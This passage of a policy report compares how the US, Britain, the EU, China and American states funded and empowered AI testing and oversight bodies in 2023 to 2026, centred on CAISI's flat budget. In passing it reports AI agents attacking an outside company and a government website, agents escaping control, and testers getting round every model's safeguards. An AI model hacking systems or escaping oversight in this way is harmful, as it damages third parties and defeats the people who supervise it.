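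Congress did not add funding either. In early August, about two weeks after the disclosure, the Senate voted 90 to 6 to extend 2026 funding levels until 11 December, and the House agreed in September. This kept CAISI's funding at the $10 million rate into a fourth fiscal year. The Senate had released none of its own spending bills by then because of a dispute over the defence budget, and Congress postponed the final 2027 figures until after the November elections.

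A stopgap law normally repeats earlier funding levels, so this one is weak evidence that legislators had rejected a larger budget for CAISI. But after universities and researchers campaigned against changes to the rules for federal grants, Congress included a new provision in the law to block those changes. Congress could add something new when an organised group pressed for it, but no comparable group of constituents depends on CAISI.

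Democrats won both chambers in November, according to a headline summary beside Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY '27 NDAA*. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, had said she would have supported the $100 million amendment, so a new version of the bill might provide more money. It would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

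### Proposals from industry and think tanks

OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI before its models attacked anyone. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on 2 June, proposes a permanent office with adequate funding, flexible hiring and secure computers for classified work. Once the office had the capacity, the most capable models would have to undergo its evaluation before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release.

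The proposal also sets a deadline for CAISI's evaluations. If CAISI missed the deadline because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty. Suppose the deadline is 30 days and CAISI can complete one evaluation a month. If three companies submitted models in the same month, two of those models could legally go on sale before CAISI had finished evaluating them. A legislature that underfunded CAISI would in effect make the tests optional, though OpenAI says new duties should come with the resources to perform them.

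In return, OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, which it says would provide "regulatory certainty". Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a similar exchange in a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million for CAISI, which would license private auditors. Large developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the auditors would need sufficient access to company materials and would send their audits to CAISI.

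Democrats objected to overriding state laws, and some Republicans thought the rules would harm innovation. Transformer judged in July that the override had left the draft almost no chance of passing in that Congress. The most generous plan for CAISI was tied to the most controversial part of AI policy. H.R. 9363 avoided the dispute by not overriding state laws, but it omitted most of the funding and the requirement to hire auditors.

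Think tanks of different kinds also wanted more capacity. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from the free-market Manhattan Institute, argued in June that CAISI had the right focus but too few resources. In August the Institute for Progress recommended at least $84 million a year. It was responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research.

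The institute was unsure how much automated research would speed up AI, or how dangerous that would be. It favoured steps that would be cheap or useful even if the danger never appeared, and a larger CAISI is one example. It also warned against creating a regulatory system that somebody could misuse. An advocate can want officials to know much more about AI without giving them much more power over it, which may be why so few people publicly opposed a bigger testing budget.

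### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced a voluntary safety accord at the White House. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* says the companies promised to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems were working as intended. They also promised to try to keep their tools from hacking other systems in unintended ways. ABC News reported that Trump called for "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor the companies.

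The promise about hacking shows that the recent attacks had influenced the accord, but the administration's view of the danger had not obviously changed. Trump had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

Five days after the accord, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the director of the federal personnel office. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff, and its stated purpose is to coordinate the government so that America continues to lead in AI. The force could help CAISI by settling disputes between agencies or speeding up hiring. But its purpose could also make safety secondary, as the Atomic Energy Commission's duty to promote nuclear power sometimes did.

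In November ABC News carried an Associated Press report that officials at CAISI, by then called CAISSI, had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. The report relied on two anonymous former officials. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISSI prominence and money.

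A testing office can be close to senior officials without being compromised. OpenAI wants CAISI's director to report to a cabinet member, and H.R. 9363 would give the director a line to the National Security Council, but both plans would define the office's job in statute. Staff who answer informally to the White House have less protection if their results are unwelcome, and an office that doesn't publish can't show outsiders that nobody changed its conclusions.

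### Attention, intervention and capacity

How one judges the events of 2026 depends on whether one counts attention, ad hoc interventions or durable capacity. Attention means hearings, speeches and proposals. An ad hoc intervention uses an existing power against a particular problem. Durable capacity is oversight capacity that will still exist for the next model.

| Date | Trigger | Decision | Money | Authority | What lasted |
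|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct–Nov 2023 | New language models, with no disaster | Executive order and AI Safety Institute | $10 million a year from fiscal 2024 | Duty to report, testing by agreement | The institute and its budget |
| Jan–June 2025 | Change of president | Order revoked, institute renamed CAISI | No change | Duty to report ended | Voluntary testing |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Task force and emergency meetings | No new appropriation | Existing powers | Interest in a regular process |
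| April 2026 | Partly hostility to Anthropic | CAISI's head removed | No change | No change | No permanent head in November |
| By June 2026 | Concern about cyber capabilities | Executive Order 14409 | No new appropriation | Voluntary early access, with the NSA deciding which models qualify | A classified process |
| June 2026 | No public explanation | CAISI stops publishing assessments | No change | No change | Still not publishing in November |
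| June 2026 | Concern about AI security | H.R. 9363 clears committee | $20 million a year if enacted and funded | Voluntary tests, no enforcement | Not enacted by mid-November |
| By July 2026 | Mythos and Fable | Export controls | No new appropriation | Existing export powers | No new role for CAISI |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face attack | Calls for more money at a hearing | No change | No change | Support for a larger budget |
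| Sept 2026 | Reports of agents escaping control | White House accord | None announced | Voluntary audits | Too early to tell |
| Oct 2026 | Follow-up to the accord | Clayton heads a new force | None announced | Coordination | In place in November |
| Nov 2026 (reported) | No public explanation | CAISSI staff asked to report to the White House | Still $10 million | Informal supervision | Too early to tell |

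The clearest lasting gain was the founding of the institute in 2023. Order 14409 may be another, but its value depends on companies' cooperation and on resources the public can't see. The rest of 2026 brought much attention and some forceful intervention, but CAISI's appropriation did not change.

### Capability, incidents or industry

Dangerous capabilities best explain the timing of these measures. The institute followed the first widely used chatbots, the task force came within days of Mythos, and the export controls applied to particular powerful models. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that awareness of cyber risks and the chaotic response to Mythos had prompted lawmakers' interest in a more consistent system. The Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill before it was known that an AI agent had attacked an outside company.

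Capability explains the size of the response much less well. CAISI had the same appropriation in 2026 as in 2024, even though models had become more capable. Officials also had to rely partly on Anthropic's own description of Mythos, and some distrusted Anthropic.

Actual incidents seem to have influenced the accord, which directly mentions unintended hacking, and they made existing requests more urgent. But the strongest federal action against a model came before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and the response afterward was a voluntary agreement. It may be too soon to judge, because Congress took years to act after some disasters in other sectors. The attack also harmed companies and computers but caused no deaths, and deaths might have kept the public's attention.

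Industry's wish for predictable rules better explains what the proposals contain. Deadlines, a single national standard and tests that give the government no veto all suit a large developer that wants to know when it can release a product. The export controls must have made predictability more attractive, since companies had just seen how suddenly officials could act. But the wish for predictability doesn't explain why the appropriation didn't change even though OpenAI openly supported more money for CAISI and the committee agreed. Either the industry's support was weaker in private, or it wasn't enough to overcome the ordinary obstacles of a divided Congress and a shrinking science budget.

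These causes may work together. A frightening capability can lead officials to consider a proposal that a company has already written, and an incident can then make the proposal harder to oppose. Legislators must still complete a slow budget process to fund staff, and in 2026 that process was stalled over defence.

### Evidence of safety and voluntary promises

No increase in oversight in this record followed evidence that models had become safer. The founding of the institute, order 14409 and the House's proposed $15 million all came during growing concern about what models could do. This is only modest evidence against the expectation that governments invest more in oversight when systems become safer, because nobody had shown frontier models to be safe and the government had no such proof to respond to. The administration also removed one place where that proof might have appeared when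 it halted CAISI's publications.

The cuts and delays give little support to the opposite expectation, that governments see less need for oversight as AI becomes safer. Lutnick's objection in 2025 was to regulation, and the case for cutting NIST was about spending. Trump's claim that AI warnings were a hoax resembles the belief that safety makes oversight unnecessary, but it was not based on any improvement in safety.

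The record better supports a narrower form of the safer-systems expectation, that voluntary action can help a law that requires about the same thing. The survey evidence also supports this. OpenAI's proposal uses companies' existing commitments and their tests with CAISI as the basis for a federal law. Because developers already submit models voluntarily, requiring them to do so no longer looks impossible. So far, though, voluntary action has contributed only to proposals.

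In 2023, Biden imposed a binding reporting duty about three months after companies made voluntary commitments, so those commitments did not prevent binding rules. It is more plausible that the 2026 accord did, because the administration faced calls for stronger rules and chose promises from the companies instead. It did not explain how anyone would check those promises.

Even so, the accord can't have caused the earlier delays. H.R. 9363 had been waiting for three months when the companies signed, and the bill would not have bound them anyway. The Great American AI Act would have bound them, but it had already run into trouble over state laws. Legislators who dropped their support for mandatory audits because of the accord would be better evidence that it displaced legislation.

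## How other governments responded to the same AI systems

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for 2026, while Britain spent several times as much on testing largely the same models. The European Union passed a long law, China made developers register their models with the state, and some American states required companies to publish safety plans. These governments faced the same technology at about the same time, so the differences in their responses must come mostly from their laws, politics and industries.

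### Britain's testing body

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became UK AISI (Kraus, 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). No AI disaster had happened, and the first announcement was largely about helping Britain build and adopt large models. The purpose changed over the next few months. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May, and in June he put the taskforce under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just called for slowing the race towards "God-like AI" in a newspaper essay. By November Britain had hosted the first AI Safety Summit and turned the taskforce into a permanent institute.

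Kingdon's theory of policy windows fits this history quite well. A striking new capability had made officials see a problem, specialists had ideas about what to do, and Sunak wanted a prominent role for Britain. Money was already available, which also helped. The government could set up the institute inside a department without an act of Parliament, so it avoided the slow process that has held up CAISI's bill.

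The 2025 Spending Review, which set departmental budgets for several years, gave Britain's institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million, or about $89 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is almost six times CAISI's budget including its loan, which Transformer counts, and about nine times its appropriation alone. Britain spends roughly $1.30 per resident each year on its institute, and the United States spends about 4 cents on CAISI, though the US figure leaves out the National Security Agency's classified tests.

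UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT (2026), the science department that houses it. Transformer estimates that UK AISI has over three times as many staff as CAISI. That is plausible, since CAISI's appropriation would pay for about 28 technical employees at the Institute for Progress's figure for cost per employee.

UK AISI cannot make a company change or withhold a model, but companies and ministers pay attention to it. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each listed several weaknesses that UK AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. UK AISI also works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser.

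On 30 November 2026 the prime minister's office published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). As Inc. Russia (2026) summarises it, the institute warned that AI's growing role in AI research could greatly speed up progress in 2027, and that nobody had reliable evidence that existing safeguards would control more powerful systems. It acknowledged that many of its figures came from the developers. The same day the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the world had reached a "tipping point" on AI and promised to put the technology at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

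The day after, UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its hardest simulated cyberattack. The institute had spent five months building the test, which had no human defenders, and GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in just over five hours. A testing body that has to replace its tests this often needs a growing budget to learn as much about each new model as it did about the last.

Funding does not guarantee access to models, however. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American developers to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The institute regained access after 17 days, and by 12 October it was testing models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. A British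 law might not have prevented the gap. Parliament could ban the sale of an untested model in Britain, but it would struggle to make an American company hand over a model that the American government wanted to hold back.

Parliament has had some trouble overseeing UK AISI. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), a group of MPs, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to answer a meeting request and had then offered a date when members would be away.

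### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. In September 2026, after a change of prime minister, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported that the expected bill had still not appeared. An MP had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but it lacked the government's support, and such bills rarely become law.

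Economic growth is one reason for the delay. Ministers want to attract AI companies and prefer to let existing regulators deal with AI according to how people use it, as International Business Times UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* explains. The success of UK AISI may also have weakened the case for a law. When an MP asked in May 2026 how the government was making sure companies developed AI responsibly, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, mentioned the institute first, according to Westminster Brief. In August he said Britain was the only country besides the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. He added that the government would consider regulation if the voluntary system no longer protected the public.

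Britain's voluntary arrangement looks like pre-emption by self-regulation, except that it includes a well-funded public inspector. Britain has the engineers but can't order anyone to follow their advice, which makes it nearly the opposite of the imaginary country with a strict Floodgate Software Act and two clerks.

In October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and to look at better reporting of serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, replied that the promises included no new power, timetable or obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

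### Money after the incidents of 2026

Britain responded to the incidents of summer 2026 by increasing funding for AI oversight. On 24 October, about three months after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, the government announced an extra £120 million for UK AISI. If it spreads that sum over three years, the institute's annual budget will rise by about 60 per cent. The Budget four days later also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit is the clearest example so far of AI incidents leading a government to fund a new oversight body.

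Other events added to the pressure. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions an OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government health website and AI models that found serious flaws in the programming language PHP. Governments and companies shut down websites because of those flaws on 22 October, two days before Britain's announcement, so the shutdowns can hardly have caused it.

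The government had reasons besides the incidents to provide the money. According to its *Budget Bytes* (2026), techUK, a trade association for technology companies, had asked for more funding for UK AISI before the Budget. The £120 million was also part of an AI package of more than £700 million, much of it meant to help British companies grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) argued that AI would bring economic benefits only if the country could withstand cyber, biological and other AI-enabled threats. A minister who wants growth can support this kind of oversight without supporting rules for developers.

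Congress faced the same incidents but did not increase CAISI's appropriation. Part of the difference is that a British government with a majority in the House of Commons can expect Parliament to approve the spending it announces, while an American president needs both chambers of Congress to agree.

### The European Union's product law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT and without a major AI accident to prompt it. The Act adapted the system that the EU had used since the 1980s for goods such as toys and machinery. Under this system, manufacturers check most products themselves against common technical standards, and national authorities supervise them. The Cyber Resilience Act follows the same system.

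The EU also wanted to keep its market from dividing, as it had with the Cyber Resilience Act. Under its treaties, the prospect of 27 different AI laws was enough to justify one European law. The political scientist Giandomenico Majone argued in the 1990s that the EU's small budget pushes the Commission to regulate, because companies and national governments bear most of the costs. If he is right, we should expect the EU to have strong laws and relatively few inspectors.

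The original proposal covered uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, and in 2022 France proposed covering general-purpose models too. By late 2023 those models had become much more capable, but France had joined Germany and Italy in arguing that their developers should regulate themselves. Kraus connects this reversal to Mistral, a French AI company that raised €105 million in June 2023. Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French digital minister, warned that the act could "kill Mistral". The final act kept the rules for general-purpose models, but France's reversal fits Stigler's theory of organised interests much better than the idea that governments simply respond to capability.

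The European Commission's AI Office oversees these models. When the Commission organised the office in 2024, it planned for a staff of more than 140. This figure can't be compared directly with UK AISI's 100 technical staff, because it includes lawyers, policy specialists and people in units that promote the use of AI. The office therefore both oversees AI and promotes it, a combination that caused trouble at the Atomic Energy Commission.

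Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, test the model and order it off the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has any of these powers. By the start of December the Commission had held them for only four months, which left very little time to judge how it would use them.

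Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that a company that follows the code must define levels of dangerous capability in advance, including at least one that no current model has reached. It must also report any incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure within two days.

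The EU has been slower with "high-risk" uses such as the screening of job applicants. Companies were supposed to meet the requirements for these uses from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028. The Commission argued that the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, and many European politicians also worried about falling behind the United States and China.

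Majone's argument would predict that the authorities were unprepared. In 2025 the EU was still paying for a project to teach national officials how to supervise AI. The project produced a collection of essays, UNESCO's *Pathways on Capacity Building for AI Supervisory Authorities* (2025), in which Kevin Zandermann of the Tony Blair Institute questions whether methods from sectors such as aviation suit AI. Those methods rely on engineers being able to specify a system completely and trace the causes of its failures, which they can't yet do with a large AI model.

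### China's registration system and emergency plan

China already required internet companies to answer to the state for what they published, and in 2022 it extended this approach to recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Rules for generative AI followed in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release. Providers had to register any public AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment before releasing it. According to Zhang and colleagues, the assessment covers areas including "core socialist values", discrimination and reliability.

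China required a check before release, while Britain and the United States relied on voluntary tests. But the Chinese check was mainly meant to control content, and it did not cover models that a company used only internally. A model could pass by refusing to discuss forbidden political subjects and still be very good at hacking.

Chinese officials have since paid more attention to catastrophes. The national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases for monitoring and prevention. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Britain's testing capacity is far better documented, but *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) finds that the country's national risk register treats AI as a long-term influence on other dangers rather than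 as a possible sudden emergency.

Despite the plan, Zhang and colleagues consider China's practical preparations for an AI emergency underdeveloped. They recommend compulsory tests for catastrophic risks, which suggests that existing assessments are not enough. China publishes little about who tests its models or what they spend. In one of the few public examples, a government-affiliated research institute tested 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high risk, partly because they could help amateurs produce working attacks. Seventeen Chinese AI companies promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. One of them, DeepSeek, has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

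### Public staff and private auditors in American states

The first American state laws on frontier AI made frontier safety policies compulsory, which several of the largest developers had already published. In these policies, companies promise particular precautions if their models reach particular levels of dangerous ability. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish such a policy, follow it, and tell the state within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

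A year earlier Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and stronger precautions. We would expect from the survey experiments on voluntary programmes that a law requiring policies companies had already published would be easier to pass than one that went much further. But Newsom gave other reasons for his veto, and SB 53 had also benefited from a report by experts he had appointed.

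SB 53 gives state offices reports to read, but it does not create a laboratory to check whether companies describe their models accurately. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective in January 2027, comes closer to building public capacity by setting up an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers. The office's value will depend on whether New York hires people who understand frontier models. The act also requires developers to publish policies and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

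Two other California bills from 2025 would rely more on private parties to check AI systems. As introduced, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. A developer could use the certificate as a defence if sued over harm the model caused. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct by auditors.

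Private certification would save the state a lot of money, but the certifiers need checking. If one certifier found twice as many faults as the others, developers would have a good reason to choose one of the others. The attorney general could prevent this by withdrawing approval from lax certifiers, but only with staff who can recognise a poor test. The 737 MAX crashes showed how dangerous it can be when a regulator doesn't know enough about the work it has delegated.

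### From safety to competitiveness at summits

Governments talked mainly about the dangers of AI at the 2023 summit in Britain and the 2024 summit in Seoul. The Paris summit of February 2025 was mostly about investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there, and neither Britain nor the United States signed the closing statement. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute the same month. The G7 leaders' statement on AI that June did not contain the word "safety".

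Kraus gives four main causes for this shift: the Trump administration, international competition, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success. By success, Kraus mostly means that AI had become profitable and useful, which can happen without it becoming any safer. This cause is therefore similar to, but distinct from, the argument that safety makes oversight look unnecessary. Kraus also points out that France was already opposing rules for general-purpose models in 2023, so President Trump can't be the only cause.

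Governments' statements at summits did not reliably predict their spending. Britain gave UK AISI £240 million about four months after the Paris summit. When the government announced the institute's new name, it said that AI would not bring prosperity unless Britain could deal with the risks, according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). The change removed bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work. It may also have protected the budget, because politicians who dislike regulation often support national security.

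### The responses side by side

The CAISI row is there for comparison.

| Government and measure | Trigger | Money and staff | Authority | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: CAISI | New language models | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Voluntary tests | Founded 2023 |
| Britain: UK AISI | New language models and Sunak's interest | About £66 million a year, over 100 technical staff | Voluntary tests | Founded 2023 |
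| Britain: autumn Budget | AI incidents, industry support and growth policy | £120 million more for UK AISI, £40 million for a unit on rogue agents | No new power over developers | October 2026 |
| European Union: AI Act | Single market, then new language models | More than 140 staff planned for the AI Office | Tests, fines and withdrawal of models | Proposed 2021, powers over general-purpose models from August 2026 |
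| China: generative AI rules | ChatGPT and control of content | Little public information | Compulsory assessment before release | August 2023 |
| China: emergency plan | Official concern about catastrophes | Little public information | Planning, with no new test for developers | February 2025 |
| California: SB 53 | Concern about catastrophes, after the veto of SB 1047 | No testing laboratory | Published policies and incident reports | In force January 2026 |
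| California: SB 813 and AB 1405 | Demand for trustworthy audits | Mostly private certifiers and auditors | Optional certificates, enrolment of auditors | Introduced 2025 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Concern about catastrophes | New office in the financial regulator | Published policies and incident reports | Signed December 2025, in force January 2027 |

### Why the responses differ

Legal tradition explains the form of these responses better than their size. The EU extended its product law, and China extended its control of published content. Britain and the United States announced very similar institutes in the same week of November 2023, neither with its own statute, but the British institute soon had several times the budget of the American one.

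Political leadership helps explain that difference. Sunak took a personal interest in frontier AI, while the Trump administration removed CAISI's head and stopped it from publishing. Yet UK AISI has outlasted two prime ministers and a change of governing party, so it no longer depends on one leader's enthusiasm. Its reputation may have protected it, as Carpenter's theory would predict. UK AISI publishes its results and finds faults that companies acknowledge, and CAISI has had less chance to do either.

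Experts seem to matter most when they can reach the people in charge. Henry de Zoete, who now directs UK AISI, advised Sunak on AI in 2023. In September 2024 several prominent Chinese scientists joined an international call for governments to prepare for AI emergencies, and China added AI to its emergency plan five months later. The call may not have influenced the plan, which may already have been well under way. CAISI also has respected experts, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, but they had little influence on the decision to restrict Mythos.

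Rivalry has affected these governments differently. American officials worry that oversight will slow their own companies and help China. Britain has fewer frontier developers to slow down, and testing other countries' models gives it influence it would otherwise lack. The French reversal suggests that a government becomes less keen on rules once it has a national company to protect. China complicates the idea that rivalry discourages oversight, since it also wants to lead in AI but still requires assessments before release.

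Safer models seem to have played almost no part in any of these decisions. Britain is the best test case because its own institute measured an improvement in safety. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time testers needed to find a general way around a model's safeguards rose from minutes to several hours between generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. Less than a year later, the government increased the institute's budget, citing the threats from AI rather than better safeguards.

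Voluntary safeguards had more influence. Zhang and colleagues show that the European code, SB 53 and the RAISE Act all rely on frontier safety policies, which companies developed first. This supports the argument that governments find it easier to require a safeguard that already exists. In these cases, however, the safeguard was a way of planning for danger, and lawmakers did not need evidence that it had made any model safe.

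All these conclusions rest on a few governments that watched and copied one another. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up bodies like UK AISI, often with British help, so counting each as a separate case would exaggerate the evidence. The same few companies also lobbied most of these governments. Britain differed from the United States in its leaders, its budget procedure and the size of its AI industry, so comparing the two can't show how much each difference mattered.
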